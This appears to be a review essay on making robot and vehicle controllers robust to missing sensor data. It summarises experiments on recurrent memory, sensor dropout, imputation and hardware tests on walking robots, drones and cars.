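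An air-hockey experiment shows more clearly how much memory can help a controller. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) simulated a robot arm that defends a goal against a sliding puck. Puck tracking cut out for up to 400 milliseconds, or 20 steps, and a flag indicated to the controller when the puck was invisible. Most of the shots came in pairs that were at nearly the same point when tracking stopped but then headed for opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory cannot tell the two shots apart at that moment.

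With the puck always visible, a controller with a recurrent world model saved 99.6% of shots, and a policy without memory saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond gap in tracking, those rates fell to 96.9% and 33.3%. The two controllers also differed in training algorithm, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Fan and Obst therefore erased the better controller's hidden state when tracking stopped, and its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. Nothing else had changed, so this drop directly measures how much the controller relied on observations from before the gap.

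They then trained smaller policies to copy this controller, and the type of memory turned out to matter a great deal:

| Memory of the smaller policy | Shots saved with a 400 ms gap |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| Last ten observations of the puck | 86.0% |
| GRU | 97.8% |
| Simple linear memory | 98.3% |

Ten observations cover only 200 milliseconds, so halfway through the longest gap this policy's input no longer included any sighting of the puck. The linear memory is about as simple as a recurrent memory can be. Each of its 64 numbers fades at its own learned rate while the network adds new information. Fan and Obst suggest that this simple memory was enough because a hidden puck keeps sliding at nearly constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a wall. They expect more complex memory to be necessary when the hidden object can change its behaviour, for example because an opponent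 makes a decision.

A policy that has a memory may also fail to use it. A network that learns by copying demonstrations can usually reduce its error fastest by relying on the current image, so it may never learn to store anything. *SmoLSTM* (2026), a robot-control network, addresses this with a form of observational dropout. In training, a marker meaning "absent" replaces the whole observation at 15% of the steps, so the network has only its memory to act on. Each sensor stream also has a 10% chance of being blank. This is closer to preparing for sensor loss than the original method, because the marker signals that the observation is missing.

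### Practising blind stretches

Hiding each frame independently produces mostly short gaps unless the peek probability is low. In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2023) instead made their agent blind for a fixed number of steps at a time. The agent converts each real observation into a new hidden state and discards the old one. While it is blind, an LSTM calculates the next hidden state from the current one and the chosen action. Other parts of the network use the hidden state to estimate the immediate reward and the value, which is the return the agent can expect from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated total of the two.

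An n-step loss trains the agent to do this accurately. The network takes a recorded stretch of N steps, looks only at the first observation, and works through the recorded actions without seeing any others. After each step n, the loss compares its blind estimate of the value, v(hₙ), with the estimate yₙ that it makes from the real observation recorded at that step:

L = [v(h₁) − y₁]² + [v(h₂) − y₂]² + … + [v(h_N) − y_N]².

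If the blind value estimate after five steps is 0.6 and the estimate from the real observation is 0.8, that step adds 0.04 to the loss. A similar term compares the predicted and actual rewards. The hidden state only has to lead to the right values. Unlike the predictions in observational dropout, it doesn't have to look like an observation. The network gets direct feedback on these values at every step instead of having to learn them from the reward alone.

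Ordonez and colleagues tested the agent in mazes with blind areas, where it could not see its position. The first maze had a shortest route of 34 steps and three blind areas, the longest of which took 8 steps to cross. Agents trained with N below 4 never reached the goal in time. All the others up to N = 12 reached it at some point, but only the agent with N = 7 took close to the shortest route.

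The areas also differed in difficulty when the researchers tested them one at a time. Agents did best from N = 3 upwards in an area with forks, from N = 4 in an open room, and only from N = 9 on a zigzag path. In recordings, blind agents sometimes got stuck repeating their last action. This works in a straight corridor but fails on a zigzag, where the agent has to turn at the right step. How long a controller can manage without observations therefore depends partly on how often it needs to change its action. By the same reasoning, a two-second gap should be easier to handle on a straight motorway than on a winding road at the same speed.

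In a second maze, a zigzag of 40 steps, some agents trained with N between 4 and 10 completed the entire route without observations, so they could cope with gaps several times longer than those in training. Agents trained with larger N did much worse, but they also failed with observations, possibly because they needed more training.

The most useful result may be that the agents did not have to act without observations while collecting experience. Ordonez and colleagues compared agents that had sometimes done so during training with agents that had always received observations, and found no clear difference. The n-step loss was enough, because it hides observations in the recordings afterwards. If this also held for vehicles, engineers could train controllers to handle gaps using recordings of normal driving, without disabling a moving car's sensors. But the evidence is thin. Most results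 are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. The agents were also trained and tested in the same maze, where each move has a predictable result, so they could succeed by memorising the route, which a driver in traffic cannot do.

Policies that plan a whole sequence of actions in advance can also keep working through gaps in observations. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested such a policy, trained from demonstrations, on ten difficult simulated tasks with observations missing at random. The policy succeeded in 52.5% of attempts, compared with about 20% for policies that planned only a short way ahead and stood still during each gap.

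### Learning the belief separately

*MEMBOT* separates remembering from acting. Its belief encoder, a recurrent network, turns the history of observations into a list of numbers called a belief state. A policy then uses the belief state to choose actions. The encoder is meant to be shared across several tasks, so that a robot does not have to relearn how to deal with missing observations for each new one.

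Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder learns from 60 expert demonstrations per task to produce belief states from which one network can copy the expert's actions and another can reconstruct the observation. The second phase uses reinforcement learning to train a policy for each task and continues to adjust the encoder. When an observation is missing, the encoder receives a row of zeros. The formulas do not list the flag for missing observations among the encoder's inputs, so it apparently has to tell from the zeros alone that an observation is missing.

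The designers tested two kinds of encoder, an LSTM and a simpler "state-space" memory, on three simulated tasks. These are the success rates when all, 80% or half of the observations arrived:

| Task | Policy | All observations arrive | 80% arrive | 50% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a plate | State-space memory | 95.0% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| | LSTM | 51.2% | 27.3% | 4.6% |
| | No memory | 46.2% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
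| Pressing a handle | State-space memory | 82.0% | 62.0% | 7.0% |
| | LSTM | 47.9% | 28.1% | 3.2% |
| | No memory | 39.3% | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Closing a drawer | State-space memory | 54.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| | LSTM | 72.1% | 71.5% | 65.8% |
| | No memory | 63.5% | 54.5% | 37.3% |

According to the abstract, *MEMBOT* maintains "up to 80% of peak performance" when half of the observations arrive. Only the drawer task comes close to this. On the other two tasks, both versions lost more than 90% of their original success. The drawer task is probably easier because the arm can keep pushing in roughly the same direction, although the paper does not test this explanation.

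A higher success rate in the table does not necessarily mean greater robustness. On the plate task with 80% of the observations, the state-space version succeeded almost twice as often as the policy without memory, but it had a similar lead when nothing was missing. It kept 47% of its own best performance, while the policy without memory kept 51%. Memory gave clearer protection on the handle task, where the figures were 76% and 52%. Two other variations made little difference. An LSTM trained on only the latest ten observations did about as well as one trained on the full history, and leaving out the reconstruction of observations usually lowered the success rate by about one percentage point or less.

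*MEMBOT* did surprisingly badly on two tasks, given how well the air-hockey controllers did. If half of the observations go missing independently, the average gap lasts only two steps, compared with 20 in the longest standard air-hockey test. One likely reason is that a sliding puck is easier to predict than contact between a robot and an object. Another is that the gaps recurred throughout each attempt, while each air-hockey shot had only one. Training was also short, at 100,000 steps per task, and the designers say this may have produced poor policies. Having a memory was not enough to ensure good performance, as was also the case for PPO in Wendland and colleagues' tests.

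### Telling the policy how old its information is

A policy can be more cautious late in a gap if its input includes how long the gap has lasted. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) adds this information to a decision transformer, a network that takes a sequence of past states and actions and picks the next action to fit a chosen total reward. When a frame is missing, this version repeats the last state and adds a code for the number of frames missing in a row. The network therefore receives different inputs for a 20 cm offset that is one frame old and the same offset when it is twenty frames old.

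The original version learned only from recordings. In *OnDeFog*, Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues (2026) added practice in simulation. They tested the new method on three simulated robots that hop, walk or run, with 0 to 90% of frames missing. Its performance fell gradually as more frames went missing, whereas a similar network without the special training got sharply worse. When few frames were missing, the new method did no better than the ordinary network and sometimes slightly worse. Yotsufuji and colleagues attribute this to hiding so many frames in training (50 or 80%). They expect the disadvantage to shrink if the engineer knows the real loss rate in advance.

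Another option is to use predictions only while they seem trustworthy. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this for robots that follow written instructions and have learned from demonstrations. If the cameras that view the whole scene fail, a world model predicts their images. It also predicts the image from the camera on the robot's wrist, which still works, so the system can compare that prediction with the real image. If the two differ too much, or the prediction fails one of three other checks, the system stops using the predicted images for the rest of the task. It then marks the failed cameras as missing, a situation the policy has trained for.

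In simulation, Jiang and colleagues cut off the scene cameras 30% of the way through tasks that the robot could complete with every camera working. With both the special training and the predictions, one of their robot policies still completed about 52% of these tasks. Without the predictions it completed about 41%, and without the training about 32%. When all the cameras failed, the predictions didn't help, because the system had no working camera to check a world model against and could only extrapolate briefly from the last images. Observational dropout is even harder on a controller because it also hides the readings of the robot's joints or the car's speed.

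## Has training with missing inputs worked on physical robots?

Most of the training experiments so far ran in simulators. Physical robots are a harder test, because their motors, joints and sensors never behave exactly as simulated. The most direct hardware test of sensor dropout used Cassie, a two-legged walking robot. Peri, Pandit and colleagues, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, reported it at a robotics conference in 2024. (The proceedings list the lead author, Skand Peri, as Skand.)

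### A network that can leave inputs out

In this design, each camera has its own small network, which turns the image into a list of 512 numbers. Each list carries a label for its camera, and a transformer combines the lists. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, accept a varying number of inputs, so if a camera fails, the program leaves out its list without substituting anything. The transformer also receives one extra input that is always present, and the output for that input gives the policy the combined information.

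Giving each joint angle or other small reading its own place in the transformer worked badly. On a simulated walking task, only one of five training runs succeeded with the largest version of the network, and none succeeded with two smaller versions. Peri and colleagues therefore put all the small readings into one list, add a mask indicator for each sensor, and pass the list through an ordinary network before the transformer.

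For each batch of training data, the program picks a random group of at least one input, but never all of them, and hides each input in the group with probability p. Inputs outside the group are never hidden, so at least one always remains. With four inputs, a p of 0.5 and every group size equally likely, all four inputs remain about 29% of the time, compared with 14% for all three sensors in the racing experiment. Only one input remains about 4% of the time.

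### Why filling in a missing reading can go wrong

Peri and colleagues compared sensor dropout with two kinds of imputation, which either replaced a lost reading with zero or used a network to predict it from the ten previous states. They first tested Walker, a simulated two-legged figure with seven sensors, removing one sensor at a time while it walked or ran, forwards or backwards. Ordinary policies earned returns of 900 to 950 with all sensors working. When a lost reading was replaced with zero, the harm was sometimes small, but losing the most important sensor could leave a return 5 to 20 times lower than losing the least important one. Predicting the reading raised the average return and narrowed the range, but the policy trained with sensor dropout did better still. On a simulated Cassie, the ordinary policy could not walk when lost readings were replaced with zero. Its return was also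 much lower with predicted readings, although the prediction network had trained on a billion recorded steps.

The predictions on Cassie were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps and deteriorated quickly after 15 to 20. The simulated robot fell after about 250 steps. A small error in a predicted joint angle leads to a slightly wrong movement, which tilts the body in a way that the recordings rarely contain, so the next prediction is less accurate and the next movement is worse. If each error made the next one 20% larger, an error of 0.1 degrees would grow to 0.6 degrees after ten steps and almost 4 degrees after twenty. Giving the network 50 previous states instead of ten made no significant difference on Walker, and an LSTM delayed the large errors only slightly.

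The comparison may have put imputation at a disadvantage. The prediction network learned from recordings of the policy trained with sensor dropout, but it filled gaps for an ordinary policy, which probably moves differently. In a further test on Walker, the policies received the zeros or predictions during training. Both did better than before but still clearly worse than the policy with the mask indicator. Training with imperfect inputs therefore seems to explain only part of the advantage of sensor dropout.

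### Simulated arms with missing cameras

The simulated robot arms received four images, a colour and a depth image from each of two viewpoints. These are the average success rates when one image was missing:

| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | Sensor dropout | Network that reconstructs the missing image | Same transformer, no hiding in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 86% | 72% | 17% |
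| Pick up a household object | 83% | 79% | 62% | 18% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 82% | 72% | 15% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 79% | 70% | 19% |
| Open a door | 76% | 77% | 65% | 28% |

The last column shows that a transformer's ability to accept fewer inputs gives little protection unless the policy has also trained with inputs missing. The choice of network also matters. Peri and colleagues tried replacing the transformer with an ordinary network that received zeroed features, much like the original version of sensor dropout. The transformer's success rate was 93% higher on average over three tasks.

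In a harder test, the policy received only one of the four images, along with the arm's joint readings. It kept about 70 to 80% of its fault-free performance on average, and succeeded nearly twice as often as the network that reconstructs images. A view of the whole scene was more useful than one from the robot's own viewpoint.

### Cassie without its shin sensors

For the hardware test, Peri and colleagues trained a walking policy in simulation for a billion steps, with random pushes in the second half, and transferred it to the real Cassie robot. They removed the readings from up to four sensors, which measure the angles and speeds of the left and right shin and tarsus (a joint lower in the leg). The ordinary policy received zeros in place of the missing readings. Cassie had to walk 2.4 metres at 0.25 metres per second, which should take 9.7 seconds, and turn once on the spot, which should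 take 24 seconds.

| Sensors lost | Walk, ordinary policy | Walk, sensor dropout | Turn, ordinary policy | Turn, sensor dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s | 25.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Left shin | fell | 9.3 s | fell | 25.2 s |
| Right shin | fell | 9.2 s | fell | 25.4 s |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 s | 7.8 s | 30.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s | 32.5 s | 26.9 s |
| Both shins | fell | 8.7 s | fell | 25.4 s |
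| All four | fell | 7.7 s | fell | 25.4 s |

The policy trained with sensor dropout never fell. This matters because Cassie can also topple if a fault cuts power to its motors. The policy's speed control was less exact than the times may suggest. With all four sensors off, it walked about 27% faster than commanded, though the ordinary policy was also 22% too fast with all sensors on.

Each entry averages only two trials. The policy completed 24 runs with at least one sensor missing, but even pooled, these runs are statistically compatible with a fall rate of up to 12%. The policy also received the correct mask indicator each time, so the test did not include fault detection.

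The choice of sensors also matters. All four removed sensors were on joints without motors, and Peri and colleagues kept every sensor that the robot's low-level motor controller needs. The policy could therefore still measure every joint it moves directly. A walking robot also has many readings that depend on each other. Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterity*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk without its inertial sensor, which measures tilt and rotation. The real robot kept its balance and recovered from pushes, though less reliably than with the sensor. In simulation, it survived 90.4% of trials, compared with 96.1% with the sensor. The difference between a joint's commanded and measured position reveals the force on it, which gives some information about how the feet press on the ground.

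Sensor dropout and the new network together increased training time by 72% on average. Without the short Walker runs, which went from 1 hour to 3.1 hours, the average increase was 27%. Cassie's training time stayed at about 70 hours, while two of the grasping tasks took 28% and 54% longer to train.

### When hiding from the start fails

Peri and colleagues hid sensors throughout training, which had not worked in an earlier experiment with a wheeled robot. In *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bohez and colleagues trained a KUKA youBot to find a drinks can in a small arena and pick it up. The robot carried one lidar and received data over an unreliable wireless link from two more in the corners of the arena. They tried a form of sensor dropout called DropPath, which hid each remote lidar half the time but never the one on the robot. DropPath gave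 poor results when they used it while the policy was still learning the task.

They therefore trained the policy with all the lidars first. This gave them a network that estimated the return from each of seven possible actions. In a second stage, they hid the remote lidars at random and trained the network to reproduce its earlier estimates, using the loss

L = [Q(all lidars) − Q(remaining lidars)]²,

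where Q is the estimated return for an action. They tested the results from 100 simulated starting positions. Without the remote lidars, the original policy did worse than choosing actions at random. After the second stage, it did about as well as a policy that had trained with only the robot's own lidar, and lost almost nothing when all three worked.

The tests on the real robot were preliminary. Its body reflected the laser beams poorly, so the researchers covered it with masking tape. They also hid 2.5% of individual beams during the second stage. They show the outcome in a video but give no success rates.

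Like the auxiliary loss in the racing experiment, this squared loss trains the network to predict averages. If the can is behind the robot, out of the remaining lidar's view, the network learns the average of the original estimates for all the places the can might be. Each of those estimates is based on the can's position remaining visible, so the average includes no extra value for turning round to look for it.

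A football experiment by Bhatt and colleagues suggests how much copying a teacher that has more information can lower a policy's success rate. A simulated humanoid had to find a ball with its foot, without cameras, and trap it. Policies that copied a teacher with access to the ball's position succeeded 31% of the time on average, though results varied widely between training runs. Policies that learned by trial and error from the robot's own limited readings succeeded 93% of the time. They learned to sweep the foot across the floor until it touched the ball, a movement the teacher never needed.

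Copying a teacher may work better when the robot doesn't have to search for anything. In *RoboDreamer*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to follow recorded human movements. A teacher learned from complete observations, then a student learned to copy it while training hid up to five of the latest observations, or a tenth of a second of data. They chose two stages because severe gaps can make reinforcement learning unstable. They ran the policy on a real G1 humanoid but didn't deliberately interrupt its sensors.

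### Hiding single readings on a four-legged robot

In *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, Dikai Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid individual readings instead of whole sensors. Their transformer receives 49 numbers from each of the last 15 steps as 735 separate inputs, and they removed a random share of these during training. The policy learned by copying a teacher, first from the teacher's recordings and then while controlling the simulated robot itself. They tried removing 0, 25, 50 and 75% of the readings in each stage. The rate in the second stage affected the result more, and they chose 75% for the first stage and 50% for the second.

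These are the average rewards on simulated slopes, stairs and obstacles, as a share of the teacher's:

| Policy | Nothing missing | 25% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hidden readings removed | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Transformer, hidden readings replaced by a learned marker | 30% | 80% | 82% |
| GRU | 94% | 92% | 79% |

The transformer with the learned marker did worst when nothing was missing, probably because markers had replaced many of its inputs throughout training and a complete set of readings was unfamiliar. Hiding many inputs during training can therefore make a policy depend on some being missing, unless training also includes enough complete observations.

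Random removal is also a poor imitation of a broken sensor. If half of the readings disappear independently, the chance that one joint's position is missing at all 15 steps is 0.5¹⁵, or about one in 33,000, so the policy almost never practises without that joint's position. Even so, when the researchers disabled joint sensors completely in simulation, the policy could handle several missing sensors before its performance dropped sharply.

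Dikai Liu and colleagues tested their policy on a Unitree A1, but no sensor failed during the test. They chose a smaller set of readings in advance, which left out 71% of the usual inputs. The trained policy did poorly with this set until they retrained its final layers. The retrained policy then walked on the real robot, which shows that the network can run with fewer sensors after some retraining. They note that a robot would still need a separate system to detect and exclude faulty sensors.

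### Cameras that fail during a task

Hardware tests from 2026 interrupt cameras while a robot is moving. In *CAP* (2026), a G1 humanoid crosses difficult ground using a forward-facing depth camera. Training corrupts the depth images with noise, blocked patches and complete failures, and teaches a world model to reconstruct the clean image. A second network uses only the robot's joint and body-motion readings. The policy receives the outputs of the world model and the second network, but no signal that the camera is faulty.

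With a clear camera, the real robot completed all 20 trials across stairs, a platform, a gap and mixed terrain. With the camera partly covered, it completed 19. With the camera fully covered, it completed all five trials on stairs but none of the 15 on the other terrain. The robot can detect a stair when its foot touches it, but it has to detect a gap before stepping into it. Training had not included complete camera failure on platforms or gaps, because crossing them requires some view of the ground ahead.

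These hardware trials did not include an ordinarily trained policy for comparison. In simulation, the full method succeeded 97.9% of the time with badly corrupted images, compared with 89.2% for a version trained without the worsening image corruption. Both succeeded 99.6% of the time with clean images, so the extra training did not measurably reduce success there. Another design trained with the same corruption succeeded only 47.6% of the time with badly corrupted images, so corrupting the training images is not enough by itself.

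*VB-Com* (2025) took a different approach on two humanoid robots, switching from a policy with vision to a "blind" one when the camera data became unreliable. In the *CAP* simulations, a similar switching system never crossed the platform, gap or hurdle when the images were badly corrupted, because it switched to blind walking while the images still contained useful information. But that system was at a disadvantage because it had trained with only normal sensor noise.

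Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy that steers a small quadrotor drone around obstacles using one to four depth cameras, placed at random for each flight. A program combines the cameras' readings into one map of distances around the drone, and a mask marks the directions that no camera covers. If a camera fails, its part of the map is marked as uncovered, a condition that occurred throughout training.

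| Working cameras at the start | Success, no failure | Success, one camera fails mid-flight | Success with one camera fewer from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 74% | 78% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% | 87% |
| 4 | 94% | 92% | 91% |

In these simulations, a drone that lost a camera in flight did at most slightly worse than one that never had it. Having one camera fewer accounts for about two thirds of the drop in performance when the drone started with two or three cameras, and all of it when it started with four. By contrast, for the robot arms given blank depth images, the missing depth itself explained less than half of the drop. Adding the mask indicator alone lowered the drone's success rate from 76% to 66%, though crashes also fell slightly. Success rose to 88% only when training also required the network to reconstruct the map and the mask.

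The real drone flew two demonstrations with camera failures. In one, it had three cameras, and one stopped working during the flight. In the other, the researchers switched off one camera and switched on another that faced the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees to point the working camera at its goal, and flew on.

Shikada and colleagues also interrupted the cameras on their real two-armed robot. Each time the robot planned its next short series of movements, there was a 10% chance that all the images would be missing. The ordinarily trained policy's successes fell from 14 out of 30 to 2. The version trained mainly without its most important input succeeded 15 times, the same as with working cameras. It still made sudden movements when the images disappeared, but smaller ones than the ordinary policy. Shikada and colleagues did not test it with the cameras off for a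 long period, and its results on individual tasks varied enough that it unplugged a cable more often with interrupted cameras (five times) than with working ones (three).

### What walking and grasping robots can show about vehicles

The robots provide good evidence that a controller can fail even when its remaining sensors are sufficient, and that training can correct this. Cassie fell under one policy when a single shin reading was missing, but walked under another policy without four readings. The same failure could happen in a car or an aircraft, because it comes from how the network learned to use its inputs.

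How much information remains after a sensor fails depends on the machine and its surroundings. Cassie's joints and feet are physically connected, so the movement of one part affects the readings from others. A car's wheel speed and inertial sensors can also partly replace each other in measuring the car's own motion, but neither can detect a stationary lorry ahead before the car hits it. The humanoid's failures at the gap are therefore a better guide than its success on the stairs to how a car would cope with losing its only forward view.

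Vehicles also have less time and fewer ways to recover. Cassie walked at 0.25 metres per second, so it would move about 12 centimetres in half a second without data. A car on a motorway would travel about 15 metres in that time. The drone could hover while it turned its working camera towards the goal. A car in fast traffic cannot safely stop to do the same, and an airliner cannot stop in flight.

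## What has been shown for cars and aircraft?

Hardly any experiment with a car or an aircraft has both trained a controller by reinforcement learning and removed sensors to see how it would cope, as researchers did with Cassie's walking policy. Most self-driving research uses imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce what a human driver or a rule-based program did in recorded situations.

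Experiments on networks that learn by imitation are relevant because these networks, like policies trained for reward, can depend too heavily on one sensor. But an imitating network without camera input during training must still copy a driver who could see the road, much like the robots that copied a better-informed teacher. A policy trained for reward may instead learn to slow down when the camera input is missing.

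### How much reinforcement learning is on the road?

Reinforcement learning already helps to train cars that carry passengers without a driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways the robotaxi company improves its driving model. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the other, a separate model called the Critic picks out poor driving from road recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the driving model to learn from. Waymo trains large models, then uses them to train smaller ones that are fast enough to run in a car. Waymo does not say how much of the final behaviour comes from reinforcement learning.

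Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate onboard system checks every path the learned model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The cars also combine cameras, lidar and radar, and a detailed stored map adds information when visibility is poor. The driving record is good evidence for the whole combination, but it cannot show what any one part contributes. Waymo's account does not mention hiding sensors during training or report how the cars drive with a sensor disconnected.

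Tesla also uses reinforcement learning. Its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), released in April, had an upgraded reinforcement learning stage to help with rare situations. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for approval in Europe, describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. The two descriptions are compatible if Tesla first trains a policy by imitation and then refines it with reinforcement learning, but neither document gives the full procedure.

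Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions and lists six cities in Texas and Florida where the company's robotaxis carry passengers without supervision.

Version 14.3 also changed the part of the network that processes camera images. Tesla says the changes sharpen perception in low visibility, the condition NHTSA is investigating, but the update includes no measurements of the improvement. Tesla's European evidence includes much lower collision rates with FSD than with manual driving, but those fleet-wide comparisons do not adjust for weather, road surface or lighting, and Tesla acknowledges that drivers may choose to use the system in easier conditions. The figures therefore cannot show how well the cars drive when their cameras are dazzled or obscured.

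### Detecting road users without one sensor

An experiment from Uber's former self-driving unit gives the clearest measurement of what sensor dropout can do with real driving data. *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models* (Mohta, Chou and colleagues, 2021) used more than three million recorded frames from dense city traffic. The network had to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around the car and predict where each would be three seconds later. It learned from recordings with known answers and did not control a car, so the experiment tested only perception and prediction.

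The network received lidar scans, radar returns and images from a front camera. During training, the researchers hid the camera and the radar independently, each 20% of the time, by setting their features to zero. They also hid the lidar's intensity readings (how strongly each point reflects the laser) 10% of the time by replacing them with the average intensity. They never hid the positions of the lidar points, because the network uses them to line up the other sensors.

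They also trained networks that never had the sensor in question, to separate the loss of information from the ordinary network's dependence on the sensor. Detection scores run from 0 to 100% and fall when the network misses objects or reports false ones:

| Missing sensor and measure | Ordinary network, nothing missing | Ordinary network, sensor missing | Sensor dropout, sensor missing | Network that never had the sensor |
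|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: detecting vehicles | 85.8% | 81.2% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Radar: error in vehicles' predicted positions | 36.0 cm | 41.3 cm | 37.7 cm | 37.3 cm |
| Lidar intensity: detecting cyclists | 72.9% | 63.7% | 72.2% | 71.6% |
| Camera: detecting cyclists in its field of view | 79.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.5% |

When the radar was lost, the ordinary network's score for detecting vehicles fell by 4.6 points. A network built without radar detected vehicles as well as the ordinary network did with it, so the entire loss came from the ordinary network's dependence on radar. Sensor dropout removed most of that loss. When the lidar intensity was missing, the score for cyclists fell by 9.2 points, of which missing information explains only 1.3.

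Sensor dropout did not help when camera data was missing. All three networks scored about the same without the camera, more than four points below the network that had it. The ordinary network did not rely too heavily on the camera for this task, so sensor dropout had no such reliance to correct, and it could not replace the detail that the camera supplies.

Sensor dropout made little difference when every sensor was working. The detection score for vehicles was 85.9% with it and 85.8% without it, and the error in their predicted positions grew by less than a centimetre. Hiding the camera more often during training improved detection when the camera was missing but worsened it when the camera was working. Mohta and colleagues also found that zeroing the camera's features worked better than feeding the network a black image, which supports the choice Liu and colleagues made in the original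 version of sensor dropout.

The networks with sensor dropout lost only a point or two in most of these tests, but how much a small loss in detection matters for driving depends on what the car misses and when. A car can safely miss a parked van on the other side of the road, but missing a cyclist for half a second while turning could be fatal. Measuring the effect on safety requires a test in which the network drives the car.

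### Driving with damaged sensors in simulation

The closest match to the original proposal is Osman's master's thesis, *Deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving* (2019). Osman trained a policy with PPO and sensor dropout in TORCS, the simulator that Liu and colleagues used with other algorithms. The policy controlled steering, acceleration and braking using range-finders, a front camera and sensors of the car's own motion. Osman added noise to the readings in some tests and blocked sensors in others.

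Sensor dropout slowed training and lowered the training reward. In the noisy tests, however, the ordinary policy earned about 59% less reward than the policy trained with sensor dropout. The thesis abstract reports the same pattern for blocked sensors but gives no separate figure. These results support the earlier TORCS findings with a more widely used algorithm, but they also come from a racing game.

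In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic driving in CARLA, a simulator with towns, traffic and traffic lights. Their network drives with a front camera and a lidar. It learned by imitating the simulator's autopilot, which has information that a real car would lack.

Sensor dropout treats a sensor as either present or missing. But mud may cover only one corner of a camera, and discarding the whole image would also discard a traffic light that is still visible. Tao and colleagues therefore train the network to estimate how reliable each part of an image or scan is. A program adds eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault to the training data, and records where the damage is and how severe it is. In most of its tasks, the network learns to give a completely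 destroyed point about 20 times the uncertainty of the same point undamaged.

The network then uses these estimates to weaken unreliable features. It multiplies the features of each area by

exp(−η × V),

where V is the estimated uncertainty and η is a positive number that the network learns. If η were 0.1, an area with an uncertainty of 1 would keep 90% of its strength, and one with an uncertainty of 20 would keep only 14%. A further factor divides trust between the camera and the lidar, with neither receiving less than 15%. The network does all this without a fault signal from outside, whereas Cassie's policy received a correct mask indicator in every trial.

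The test consisted of 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 kilometres. A randomly chosen fault affected the camera, the lidar or both in every frame of a route. The main measure was the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The table compares the network with TransFuser, an established design that combines the two sensors without estimating their reliability:

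| Damaged sensor | Driving score, TransFuser | Driving score, new network | Route completed, TransFuser | Route completed, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 | 84.6% | 91.2% |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 | 88.7% | 92.5% |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 | 77.4% | 86.8% |

The new network did better in all three conditions, but its scores are far below what a passenger car would need. With a damaged camera, its infractions alone roughly halved its score. The comparison includes no runs with both sensors intact, so it does not show how much of the poor driving came from the faults. Each result is an average of three runs of the full route set, and the runs varied too much for any single difference in driving score to be conclusive by itself.

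It is also hard to tell what produced the improvement. The networks used the same driving recordings, but Tao and colleagues do not make clear whether TransFuser also trained on damaged versions of them. If it did not, that difference in training could partly explain why it performed worse.

Another test switched off the new network's reliability weighting. With half of the data from both sensors damaged, the typical error in its planned path was about 1.3 metres, compared with 0.3 metres with the weighting on. But the network had trained with the weighting on, so switching it off also gave the later layers unfamiliar inputs. The robot arms with blank depth images had a similar problem.

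The reliability estimates also had a weakness when both sensors were damaged together. As the researchers increased the damage, the network sharply reduced the lidar's weight and increased the camera's, although the camera was deteriorating too. The network reacts more strongly to lidar damage, so the camera seems better by comparison. It also produces an overall uncertainty value that could trigger a cautious response, but the driving tests did not include such a response.

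Every fault lasted for the whole route, so the experiment also did not test what happens when a sensor fails partway through a drive. A car that loses its camera halfway round a bend has to respond within a second or two, whereas one that starts with a muddy camera can drive carefully from the beginning.

### Mud and glare on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested driving systems on a full-size Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked its lane. They disturbed the sensor data in 72 ways during the drive, provided the software could do so fast enough.

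The study used two driving systems, neither of which was trained by reinforcement learning. One was a neural network that learned to turn camera images directly into steering commands by imitating 150 drives along the street. The other grouped nearby lidar points to find obstacles, then used conventional software to plan a path around them.

Before each system drove, the researchers applied the same disturbances to recorded data and measured how much the output changed. For the camera network, they compared its steering commands with those it gave for the undisturbed images. This offline measure predicted the results on the road poorly. Larger changes in output tended to go with more failures, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (where 1 would be perfect agreement), but none of the five disturbances that ranked worst offline was among the five worst on the road.

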